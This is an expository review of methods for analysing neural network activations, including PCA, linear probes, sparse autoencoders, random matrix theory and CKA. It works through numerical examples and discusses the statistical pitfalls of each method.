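# Methods for analysing the hidden representations of deep neural networks

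## Hidden representations and the simplest ways to read them

A deep neural network computes its output in stages. An image or a sentence enters as a list of numbers, each stage turns the list it receives into a new one, and the last list is the output, such as a label, a score, or a probability for every possible next word. Engineers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but training determines what the intermediate lists contain. Researchers who study hidden representations try to find out what information these lists carry and in what form.

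Researchers were studying hidden representations before modern deep learning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this work to Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 research on concepts spread over many units, and to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 applied principal component analysis (a technique from 1901) to the hidden states of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word. Between 2016 and 2019, language researchers trained many classifiers on hidden activations to see what information they could extract. By mid-2024, researchers had applied sparse autoencoders, a newer tool, to models with billions of parameters.

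### From a network to a matrix

In its simplest form, a layer is a map $x \mapsto \sigma(Wx + b)$ (Levine 2026, *Math for AI Safety*). The layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$, adds a vector $b$, and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each coordinate. A common choice for $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each coordinate of the result is a unit, or neuron, and its value for a given input is its activation. A layer with $d$ units therefore assigns to every input a vector of $d$ activations, which is a point in a $d$-dimensional activation space.

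Transformers, the architecture behind current chatbots, keep a running vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). This vector is called the residual stream, and each block of the network adds its output to it. Much of the work on language models studies the residual stream, which has thousands of coordinates in a large model. Since each token has its own vector, an analyst has to choose which token's vector to study. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) use the one for the last token of each prompt.

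Now run $n$ inputs through the network and stack their activation vectors as rows. The result is an $n \times d$ matrix $X$. Row $i$ describes one input, and column $j$ describes how one unit responded to all of them. Subtract from each column its mean, so that every unit averages zero, and two summaries follow:

$$C = \tfrac{1}{n} X^\top X, \qquad K = X X^\top .$$

The covariance matrix $C$ is $d \times d$. Its entry for units $j$ and $k$ is large when the two rise and fall together. The Gram matrix $K$ is $n \times n$, and its entry for inputs $i$ and $k$ is the dot product of their activation vectors, a measure of how much the network's responses to the two inputs resemble each other. (Writers on superposition sometimes use "Gram matrix" for a table of dot products between feature directions, which is a different object.)

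$C$ and $K$ hold much of the same information, and the nonzero eigenvalues of $K$ are exactly $n$ times those of $C$. But they differ in two ways that matter for comparing networks. Rotating the activation space changes $C$ but not $K$, because rotation preserves dot products. The size of $K$ also doesn't depend on the number of units, so the Gram matrices of two networks with different widths can still be compared entry by entry. Kernel methods build on $K$ by replacing the dot product with another similarity score for two inputs.

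### Features as directions

A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents, but it is hard to define precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. The first would count any function of the input, including arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second would count only properties that people understand, which would exclude any that a protein-folding network has learned but biologists haven't discovered. They settled on the third, which counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they conceded that this is slightly circular.

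The usual working assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. The famous illustration comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language networks assign to words: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies close to "queen". On this view an activation vector is approximately a weighted sum,

$$a(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, \phi_i ,$$

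where $\phi_i$ is the fixed direction of feature $i$ and $\alpha_i(x)$ is how strongly input $x$ has it. The strengths may be very complicated functions of the input. Only the last step, from strengths to activations, has to be linear.

Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis, a name that covers several claims. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) lists three: a simple classifier can read a concept off the activations, adding a vector along some direction changes the output accordingly, and activations are sums of such directions. One of these claims can be true when another is false. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that a flat boundary may separate the classes of a concept even though the concept has no single consistent direction for manipulating it.

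The evidence for the linear representation hypothesis is mixed and depends on details that people tend to leave out. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counts 447 papers that used the phrase in 2025, up from 11 in 2023. It separates a strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak form, that some are. The strong form is false as it stands, because several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. No counterexample can refute the weak form, because it allows for features that aren't directions. The survey therefore recommends tying every such claim to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset.

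Whether a representation looks linear can depend on how the feature is defined. A good example is a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear classifiers trained on its activations reached only 62–75% accuracy when distinguishing black stones from white ones, but 99% when distinguishing the current player's stones from the opponent's. Colour depends jointly on whose stone it is and whose turn it is, and a linear classifier cannot multiply two properties together.

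### More features than dimensions

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $d$. According to the superposition hypothesis, trained networks use such directions to store many more features than they have dimensions. Reading one feature then also picks up a little of the others, but this interference stays tolerable as long as few features are present at once.

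*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Each feature is independently 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the single activation is $h = f_1 - f_2$. A rule that reads a positive $h$ as feature 1 and a negative $h$ as feature 2 fails only when both features are present and cancel. With $p = 0.05$, this rule recovers about 95% of the variance in each feature's value, while no linear readout of $h$ recovers more than 50%, however rare the features are. A linear tool can therefore score poorly on a feature that the activation clearly encodes.

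Elhage and colleagues showed that training does produce such arrangements, at least in tiny networks. They trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent from 90% of inputs, it represented all five, with their directions spread into a pentagon.

Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Researchers first suspected it because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, but this has other explanations. For example, if two perpendicular feature directions coincide with two neurons and are then rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features even though the directions remain perpendicular. Barez and colleagues add that sparse autoencoders can return interpretable results even without superposition, so such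 results do not prove that superposition is present either.

### The simple tools

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes taking a network apart to see what its pieces do from starting with a concept and searching for the pieces that match it. Single-unit inspection and principal component analysis need no labels and suit the first approach. Difference in means and linear probes need labelled examples, so the researcher must choose the concept in advance.

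Single-unit inspection is the oldest of these methods. The analyst sorts the inputs by their value in one column of $X$ and guesses what the top ones share. Some neurons in language models respond to French text, for example, but many units respond to a jumble of inputs. Individual coordinates may also have no special meaning, depending on the layer. Units are special in a layer that applies ReLU to each one separately, but no operation singles them out in the residual stream. One could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and get a network with identical behaviour but entirely different units.

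Principal component analysis (PCA) drops the coordinates and asks in which direction the activations vary most:

$$v_1 = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1} v^\top C v .$$

The direction of greatest variance is the eigenvector of $C$ with the largest eigenvalue, and that eigenvalue is the variance along it. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so PCA returns at most $d$ directions. If a layer represents more than $d$ features, PCA cannot give each feature its own direction.

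Beaglehole and colleagues describe a variant of PCA for studying a chosen concept. It pairs each positive example of the concept with a negative one, takes the difference of their activations, flips the sign of each difference at random, and runs PCA on the results. The random flips matter because PCA subtracts the mean before it measures spread. If every difference pointed from negative to positive, that subtraction would remove the shift the analyst is looking for.

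Difference in means is simpler still:

$$v = \mu^{(+)} - \mu^{(-)},$$

the average activation of examples with the property minus the average of those without. There is nothing to tune. It handles only yes-or-no properties, and it is blind to any property that leaves the average where it was and changes, say, only the spread.

A linear probe is a classifier trained on the activations. In its logistic form it estimates

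$$P(y = 1 \mid a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top a + b)}},$$

with weights $w$ and offset $b$ that make the known labels as probable as possible. For a numerical property the analyst fits a linear regression instead. Accuracy on examples that the probe has not seen is the score. A high score shows that the information is present in a form that a linear map can extract. Whether the rest of the network uses it is a separate claim, one that Lee and colleagues complain the literature often runs together with the first, and testing it requires changing the activations and watching the output.

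### A worked example

Take a layer with two units and four sentences.

| Sentence | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Long, French | 4 | 1 |
| Short, French | −2 | 1 |
| Long, English | 2 | −1 |
| Short, English | −4 | −1 |

There are two features behind these numbers. Length moves the activation by 3 along unit 1, up for long and down for short. Language moves it by $(1, 1)$ for French and $(-1, -1)$ for English. Both columns already average zero, and the covariance matrix is

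$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

PCA gives a first component of about $(0.99, 0.11)$, which is only 6 degrees from the axis of unit 1, so it roughly corresponds to sentence length. This component accounts for 92% of the variance but is nearly useless for telling the languages apart. Length also dominates the Gram matrix, where the long French sentence has a dot product of 7 with the long English one and −7 with the short French one.

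For language, the French mean is $(1, 1)$ and the English mean is $(-1, -1)$, so the difference in means is $(2, 2)$, a direction at 45 degrees. This is exactly the direction in which language moves the activations, but it is a poor classifier. Projecting the four sentences onto it and splitting them at zero misclassifies two, because differences in length affect the projection more than differences in language do. The first principal component misclassifies the same two sentences.

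A linear regression on the labels (+1 for French, −1 for English) gives the weights $C^{-1}(1,1)^\top = (0, 1)$. It uses only unit 2 and classifies every sentence correctly. The regression corrects the difference in means for the covariance, which turns the weights away from the direction in which length adds noise.

The best choice of "language direction" depends on its use. The probe's $(0,1)$ is better for reading the language from an activation, while the difference in means, $(2,2)$, is better for changing the activation. Adding $(2,2)$ to the short English sentence gives exactly the short French one, whereas adding $(0,2)$ gives $(-4,1)$, which matches none of the four sentences. Levine points out that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of mathematical object, and that relating them requires choosing an inner product. *Belief Dynamics* treats the two as aligned, explicitly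 assuming that the directions of different concepts hardly interfere. That assumption fails here because the length and language directions are 45 degrees apart.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to find the feature directions without labels, and to find more of them than there are dimensions. It is itself a small network. An encoder turns an activation vector $a$ into a much longer vector $z$, a decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $a$, and a sparsity rule keeps most entries of $z$ at zero:

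$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}\, a + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat a = D z + c .$$

The columns of $D$ are the dictionary, one direction per latent. The entry $z_i$ is how much of direction $i$ goes into rebuilding this particular activation. Training runs over a large collection of activations and minimises

$$\| a - \hat a \|_2^2 + \lambda \| z \|_1 ,$$

where $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. One would rather penalise the number of nonzero entries, but that count is flat almost everywhere and gives gradient descent nothing to follow. The columns of $D$ must have length one. Otherwise the autoencoder could shrink $z$, stretch $D$ to compensate, and lower the penalty without becoming any sparser.

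The penalty also shrinks the values of latents that should be active. Later designs avoid this. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest latent values for each input, with $k$ commonly between 32 and 150. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each latent and pass values above it unchanged.

A person or another language model names a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most. This is single-unit inspection applied in a new set of coordinates. The analyst chooses the dictionary's size, so it is not an estimate of how many features the network has.

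Sparsity doesn't guarantee the right directions either. Suppose a dictionary for the four sentences has four latents. One natural dictionary has directions for long, short, French and English. Each sentence then activates two latents, whose values sum to $3 + \sqrt 2 \approx 4.4$. Another dictionary has one direction per sentence. Each sentence then activates a single latent, whose value is the length of the sentence's vector, 4.1 for two of them and 2.2 for the others. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the sparsity penalty is lower for the second, which has no latent for French. Shi and colleagues describe the same effect in real dictionaries, where one latent for a combination adds less to the penalty than two latents for its parts.

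The standard measure of how well an autoencoder or a set of principal components rebuilds the activations is explained variance,

$$1 - \frac{\sum_i \| a_i - \hat a_i \|^2}{\sum_i \| a_i - \mu \|^2},$$

with $\mu$ the mean activation. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than answering with the mean every time. For the first $k$ principal components it equals the sum of their eigenvalues divided by the sum of all of them. It weights every direction by its variance and by nothing else. In the example, 92% was compatible with losing most of the language feature, and 100% did not distinguish a dictionary with a latent for French from one without.

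### What a more elaborate method has to show

Even when a linear probe scores above chance, the result needs a null baseline, which is the score that the same method gives when there is no relationship to find. With $d$ units and at most $d + 1$ examples in general position, a linear probe can fit any labels, even random ones. For a layer with four thousand units, that means up to 4,001 examples. Testing on fresh examples exposes this overfitting, but the score can still mislead in other ways. Networks with random weights already make many properties of the input linearly readable, so even a good score on fresh examples may not be a result of training.

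One test of a more complex method is whether it beats the simple tools on the same layer with the same labels. The simple tools do miss some properties, such as those that change only the spread of activations or depend on the product of two features. A nonlinear method that recovered stone colour from the Othello network would beat a linear probe that reached only 62–75%, but it would lose most of that advantage if the linear probe were trained to label stones as "mine" and "yours" instead.

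## What theory says about noise in high-dimensional activations

A trained network is normally deterministic, so it produces the same activations if it processes the same input twice, apart from rounding errors. Researchers still describe part of an activation vector as noise, and they use the word for three different things.

Sampling noise comes from the analyst's choice of inputs. A different set of ten thousand sentences would give slightly different means, covariances and probe weights, and the differences shrink as the number of inputs $n$ grows. Interference from other active features is the same every time the network receives a given input, so collecting more inputs does not reduce it. Sometimes "noise" means structure that nobody has explained yet, which may be regular and may strongly affect the output.

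Shi and colleagues split a linear readout in a way that helps to separate these. If an analyst reads feature $i$ by taking the dot product of the activation $a$ with a direction $v$, the result is

$$v^\top a = \underbrace{\alpha_i\, v^\top \phi_i}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_j\, v^\top \phi_j}_{\text{interference}} + \underbrace{v^\top \xi}_{\text{the rest}} ,$$

where $\xi$ is the part of the activation that the listed features do not account for. Sampling noise enters through $v$, because the analyst has to estimate it from a limited number of inputs. Theory gives precise predictions for sampling noise and interference, though only under strong assumptions.

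### Random directions are nearly perpendicular

Two random directions in 4096 dimensions, a common width for language models, are almost always within a few degrees of perpendicular, whereas in a plane they can easily be 20 degrees apart. If we rotate the axes so that a fixed unit vector $u$ points along the first one, the cosine between $u$ and a random unit vector $v$ is the first coordinate of $v$. The squares of $v$'s $d$ coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages $1/d$. The cosine is equally likely to be positive or negative, so it has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.016 at $d = 4096$.

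Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) proved in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* that the angles between many random directions approach a normal distribution around 90 degrees as the dimension $d$ grows. When $d$ is about 4,000, one standard deviation is about 0.9 degrees. A cosine of 0.1 between two directions chosen in advance would then be more than six standard deviations from zero.

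But analysts often search many directions for the closest match. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has 65,536 latents and the analyst looks for the one closest to a probe's direction. The largest of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution is a little below $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, so the best match reaches a cosine of about 0.07 even if every latent is random. Comparing all the latents with each other involves two billion pairs, and Cai and colleagues' formula puts the closest pair at about 0.10. A cosine of 0.3 would be far above what either search finds by chance, provided the directions have no preferred orientation.

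Distances behave the same way, because the squared distance between two unit vectors is $2 - 2\cos\theta$. At $d = 4096$, random unit vectors are about $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.414$ apart, with a standard deviation of 0.011. Among 10,000 of them, the nearest neighbour of a given vector is about 1.37 away and the farthest about 1.46, so being the nearest neighbour is very weak evidence of similarity.

Collecting more data is also not a practical way to fill the gaps between points, because the number of points needed grows exponentially with dimension. In a standard example from *Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026), a hundred points cover an interval of length 1 at a spacing of 0.01, but a five-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 needs $10^{10}$ points for the same spacing.

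This concentration of distances makes the Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\|x-y\|^2 / 2s^2)$, give nearly the same score to every pair of different inputs, because the kernel depends only on distance. After centring, the Gram matrix is close to a multiple of a matrix that does not depend on the inputs. Two unrelated representations can then have very similar Gram matrices, which is one reason centred kernel alignment needs its own null baseline.

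### How much interference to expect

Suppose a feature and $k$ others are each present with strength 1, and all their directions are random. The dot product of the activation with the first feature's direction is 1 plus the sum of $k$ cosines. Each cosine has variance $1/d$, and the variances of independent terms add, so the interference has standard deviation $\sqrt{k/d}$. For $k = 100$ and $d = 4096$, this is 0.16.

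A single extra active feature distorts a reading more when there are fewer dimensions. Levine calculates that in the two-dimensional pentagon Elhage and colleagues observed, a feature's reading rises from 1 to 1.31 when one neighbouring feature is also active.

Training could in principle arrange the directions better than chance, but when features greatly outnumber dimensions there is little to gain. For $N$ unit directions in $d$ dimensions, a bound that Shi and colleagues review implies an average squared cosine of at least

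$$\frac{N-d}{d\,(N-1)} .$$

With 65,536 features in 4096 dimensions, this is 94% of the random value. The best possible arrangement would lower the interference only from 0.156 to 0.151. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) derives a formula for interference in which the same factor is multiplied by the number of active features and their average squared strength. A feature of strength 3 therefore contributes nine times as much variance as one of strength 1.

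Whether noise of 0.16 matters depends on the task. A rule that declares a feature present when its reading exceeds 0.5 is wrong about 0.07% of the time for a single feature. Applied to all 65,536 features, the rule finds nearly all of the 100 that are present but also raises about 45 false alarms, so almost a third of the features it reports are absent.

A decoder given all the directions can do better by searching for the smallest set of features that adds up to the observed activation. According to a compressed sensing theorem that Levine quotes, this search recovers the strengths exactly if the directions are random and $d$ exceeds some constant times $k \ln(N/k)$, which is about 650 in this example. A single linear readout that must work for every combination of $k$ features needs a width that grows almost as fast as $k^2$. Some interference can therefore be removed in principle, but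 in practice the directions are unknown, and an analyst who estimates them with a sparse autoencoder loses the guarantee of exact recovery.

The calculation also assumes that the overlaps have random signs and so mostly cancel. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) argues that interference behaves like unstructured noise only when features are sparse and weakly correlated. If 100 active features each have a positive cosine of 0.016 with the readout direction, the overlaps add up to 1.6, which is larger than the signal. Such overlap can be useful between features that usually occur together. For example, overlap between the directions for French articles and French names strengthens the correct reading in French text, but it causes an error when a French name appears in an English sentence.

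### What PCA finds in pure noise

Sampling noise is easiest to study in a matrix with no structure, such as an $n \times d$ matrix of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. Every direction has the same true variance, so there are no real principal components. PCA still returns components with unequal eigenvalues.

In 1967, Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out how unequal. Let $n$ and $d$ grow while the ratio $\gamma = d/n$ stays fixed at a value of at most 1. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix then fill an interval with density

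$$\rho(\lambda) = \frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+ - \lambda)(\lambda - \lambda_-)}}{2\pi \sigma^2 \gamma \lambda}, \qquad \lambda_\pm = \sigma^2 \left(1 \pm \sqrt{\gamma}\right)^2 .$$

*Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) states the conditions: the entries are independent, follow the same distribution, and have a finite fourth moment, which rules out very frequent extreme values.

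For 10,000 inputs and 4096 units, $\gamma = 0.41$ and $\sqrt\gamma = 0.64$. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, the eigenvalues run from $0.36^2 \approx 0.13$ to $1.64^2 \approx 2.69$. The top component seems to have about twenty times the variance of the bottom one, although both have a true variance of 1. This happens because PCA fits its directions to the sample, and with 4096 dimensions there is always some direction along which these inputs happen to spread widely.

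The range of eigenvalues narrows slowly with more data, and still runs from 0.88 to 1.13 with a million inputs. With only 1,000 inputs, at least 3,096 eigenvalues are exactly zero and the others lie between about 1.05 and 9.1. Noise alone should therefore produce a smoothly declining series of eigenvalues.

### When a real direction becomes visible

The spiked covariance model adds one real direction to this noise. The variance is 1 in every direction except along a unit vector $v$, where it is $\lambda > 1$. PCA detects $v$ only if

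$$\lambda > 1 + \sqrt\gamma .$$

Above this threshold, according to formulas in *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026), the top eigenvalue and the squared cosine between the top component $\hat v$ and the real direction approach

$$\hat\lambda = \lambda\left(1 + \frac{\gamma}{\lambda - 1}\right), \qquad (\hat v^\top v)^2 = \frac{1 - \gamma/(\lambda-1)^2}{1 + \gamma/(\lambda-1)} .$$

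*Sparse PCA* (2024) notes that at or below the threshold, the top eigenvalue stays at the Marchenko–Pastur edge and the top component becomes perpendicular to $v$. PCA then doesn't return even a rough version of the real direction.

With labels, the direction can be estimated from a difference in means, which has no threshold. Suppose the real direction $v$ belongs to a yes-or-no feature that half of the inputs have, and that the feature moves the activation by $\sqrt{\lambda - 1}$ either way along $v$. The true difference in means then has squared length $4(\lambda-1)$. Sampling noise adds $4/n$ in each of the $d$ coordinates, or $4\gamma$ in total. The squared cosine between the estimated difference and $v$ is therefore about $(\lambda-1)/(\lambda-1+\gamma)$. For 10,000 inputs and 4096 units, the two methods compare as follows.

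| True variance along $v$ | Top eigenvalue | Cosine of top component with $v$ | Cosine of difference in means with $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.69 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 1.5 | 2.69 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 2.82 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 3.61 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 10.46 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

For a feature of variance 1.5, the difference in means, which uses labels, approximates the feature's direction well from the same data in which PCA recovers nothing. PCA would need more than $d/(\lambda-1)^2 = 16{,}384$ inputs to detect the feature. Failure to find a property without labels is therefore weak evidence that the property is absent.

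Even above the threshold, the estimated direction can be poor. When the true variance is 2, the top component is 50 degrees away from $v$. *Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) uses this theory to clean up the weight changes made by fine-tuning. It places the cut-off above the noise edge, about 15% higher for square matrices, because components just above the edge are so inaccurate that keeping them adds more error than signal.

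The difference in means can also mislead, because the estimate has length $2\sqrt\gamma = 1.28$ even when the labels are random. Along that direction the two meaningless groups appear 1.28 standard deviations apart, and a cut halfway between them classifies 74% of the 10,000 inputs correctly. On fresh inputs the accuracy is 50%.

Testing on new inputs also helps with PCA. In pure noise, the top component has a variance of 2.69 on the inputs used to find it and 1 on new inputs. When the data contain a real direction of variance 2, these figures are 2.82 and 1.42. The two cases are therefore hard to tell apart on the original inputs, but not on new ones.

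### Where the assumptions fail

A simple rule based on the Marchenko–Pastur law treats eigenvalues above the law's upper edge as signal and the rest, called the bulk, as noise. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026) presents two tools built on this idea. One compresses a network by keeping only the directions whose eigenvalues are above the edge and then retraining. The other, described separately in *EigenTrack* (2025), monitors a language model for false statements by tracking how far the model's activation spectrum is from the Marchenko–Pastur prediction.

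Real activations violate the law's conditions in several ways. First, they are not independent. EigenTrack, for example, computes its spectra from windows of about 30 consecutive tokens, which share much of their context. As an extreme case, suppose that 10,000 tokens consist of 2,500 distinct activation vectors, each repeated four times. The spectrum is then that of 2,500 inputs, and pure noise produces eigenvalues up to 5.2. An analyst who used $n = 10{,}000$ would put the edge at 2.69 and mistake the noise eigenvalues above it for signal.

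Heavy tails have a similar effect. If a unit's activation jumps to 200 on just one of the 10,000 inputs, that value adds $200^2/10{,}000 = 4$ to the unit's variance, enough to push an eigenvalue past the edge.

The Marchenko–Pastur law also assumes equal variance in all directions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a single component holds about 93% of the variance in the middle layers of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Even with random weights, the top component holds 4–5%, more than twenty times what the law predicts for that many units and inputs. An eigenvalue above the law's upper edge therefore doesn't prove that training created structure in that direction.

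The $1/\sqrt d$ baseline for cosines is also unreliable when variance is unequal across directions. Suppose an analyst computes two differences in means from two sets of random labels. If all directions have equal variance, the cosine between the differences is typically around 0.016 at $d = 4096$. If one component holds 93% of the variance, both differences point mostly along it, and their cosine exceeds 0.7 in absolute value more often than not.

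EigenTrack can still detect false answers if the bulk isn't noise, because it only needs the distance from the Marchenko–Pastur curve to differ between true and false answers. On a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, Ettori reports a detection score of 0.894, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

For compression, the claim about the bulk matters more, and the evidence for it is mixed. Ettori's method removed 81% of the parameters of BERT-base, an older language model, while average accuracy on three language tasks rose by 1.8%. But *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) found that keeping only the top principal components of the activations between blocks made GPT-2 much worse at predicting text. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, rose from 47 to 3,441 with 8 of 768 directions, which held about 95% of the variance. With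 256 directions and about 99.9% of the variance, it was still 145.

The two experiments are compatible, because Ettori retrained the network after each cut and Salfati did not. A retrained network can learn to do a narrow task with the directions that remain, so its performance is little evidence of which directions the original network used. Salfati's test addresses that question more directly, but it cut directions from several consecutive blocks, so errors could build up and later blocks received activations unlike any in training. The test shows that the discarded directions matter jointly, but not which ones.

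In weight matrices, at least, the small end of the spectrum of singular values can hold learned structure. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches its principal directions. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) removed parts of the weight matrices of a larger Pythia model according to their singular values. In some types of matrix, removing the smallest tenth of the singular values did more harm than removing a tenth from the middle. In one BERT matrix, directions at both the top and the bottom of the spectrum had cosines above 0.5 with principal components of the activations, while the best match by chance among 768 components would be about 0.12.

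Activations also contain a lot of regular structure that nobody has interpreted. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined a transformer on a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name. A sparse autoencoder explained 99.7% of the variance at the final token, and its ten largest latents alone explained 84%, which would be impossible if the variance were noise spread evenly over hundreds of dimensions. But the fifteen latents that responded selectively to names explained only 30.7%. Using more inputs would not remove the rest of the variance, and no formula for random matrices can determine whether it is related to names.

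## Kernels that compare two representations

Suppose two networks with the same architecture learn the same task from different random starting weights. Unit 7 of the first network has no special relation to unit 7 of the second, because swapping two units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change a network's behaviour. Pairing each unit with its most correlated counterpart in the other network can also fail, because a property represented by one unit in the first network may involve fifty in the second, and some units have no partner if the layers have different widths.

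Gram matrices avoid this problem because each entry corresponds to a pair of inputs, whatever the width of the network. If both networks process the same $n$ inputs, the analyst can check whether inputs that are similar in one network are also similar in the other. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) points out that the choice of similarity score for pairs of inputs also determines which differences between networks the comparison ignores, since a change that does not alter the Gram matrix cannot affect the result.

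### From two Gram matrices to one score

The most common comparison of this kind is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the activation vectors that the two networks assign to input $i$. The calculation starts with a kernel $k$ for the first network and a kernel $l$ for the second, which give the matrices

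$$K_{ij} = k(x_i, x_j), \qquad L_{ij} = l(y_i, y_j).$$

The next step is to centre both matrices, so that every row and column adds up to zero:

$$K_c = HKH, \qquad L_c = HLH, \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf 1 \mathbf 1^\top .$$

Multiplying the centred matrices entry by entry and adding up the products gives the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC):

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2} \sum_{i,j} (K_c)_{ij} (L_c)_{ij} .$$

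HSIC is large when the same pairs of inputs have high or low similarity in both networks, but it also grows with the size of the activations. CKA divides that out:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} (K_c)_{ij} (L_c)_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (K_c)_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (L_c)_{ij}^2}} .$$

The sum in the numerator is $\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)$, and the two in the denominator are $\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)$ and $\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)$, apart from the factor $1/(n-1)^2$, which cancels. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centred Gram matrices, treated as vectors, and ranges from 0 to 1.

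In linear CKA, the kernel is the dot product. If the columns of $X$ and $Y$ have mean zero, the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The entries of $Y^\top X$ are proportional to the covariances between each unit of one network and each unit of the other. Linear CKA therefore compares every unit with every other unit and adds up the results, without having to decide which ones match.

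The four sentences in the first section's worked example had activations $(4,1)$, $(-2,1)$, $(2,-1)$ and $(-4,-1)$. We can compare that layer with a network that has a single unit, equal to $+1$ for long sentences and $-1$ for short ones. Then $Y^\top X = (12, 0)$, and linear CKA is $144/(40.6 \times 4) = 0.89$. If the single unit marks French and English instead, $Y^\top X = (4,4)$ and the score falls to 0.20. Linear regression can recover both properties exactly from the layer, but the scores differ because length accounts for most of the variance.

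The usual nonlinear version uses the Gaussian kernel, with its bandwidth set to some fraction of the median distance between inputs. It can detect relationships that linear CKA misses. For example, if one network has a single activation that takes the values $-1$, $0$ and $1$ equally often, and the other has its square, the covariance is zero and so is linear CKA. With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, HSIC is zero only if the two representations are statistically independent. But Kornblith and colleagues found that the two kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments.

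### Which changes leave the score alone

Linear CKA is unaffected by rotating or reflecting the activation space, reordering the units, adding the same vector to every activation, or multiplying all activations by the same number. The Gaussian version has the same invariances if the bandwidth scales with the median distance.

Stretching some directions more than others does change the score. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure that ignores every invertible linear map gives almost all representations the same score when there are at least as many units as inputs. Such a measure would otherwise be appealing, because the next layer's weights can undo any invertible linear map. It fails because, with that many units, an invertible linear map can turn almost any representation of the inputs into any other. A linear probe can fit any labels when it has enough units for a closely related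 reason.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) has this weakness. It finds a weighted sum of units in each network such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then looks for further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The relation to CKA is clearest in terms of principal components. Let $u_i$ and $w_j$ be the unit-length eigenvectors of the two centred Gram matrices, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$. If the narrower network has $d_1$ units, the mean squared canonical correlation and linear CKA are

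$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{d_1} \sum_{i,j} (u_i^\top w_j)^2, \qquad \mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i \mu_j (u_i^\top w_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}} .$$

CCA weights every component equally, while CKA weights each by its variance. In the four-sentence example, CCA gives the maximum score of 1 to both the length unit and the language unit.

Kornblith and colleagues argued for weighting by variance because networks trained from different starting points have similar high-variance components. They trained ten small image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights and tested, for each layer, whether the most similar layer in another network was the corresponding one. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% and 10.6% for two versions of CCA. CKA with a Gaussian kernel also reached 99.3% at its best bandwidth,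 so the nonlinear kernel gave no gain in accuracy on this test.

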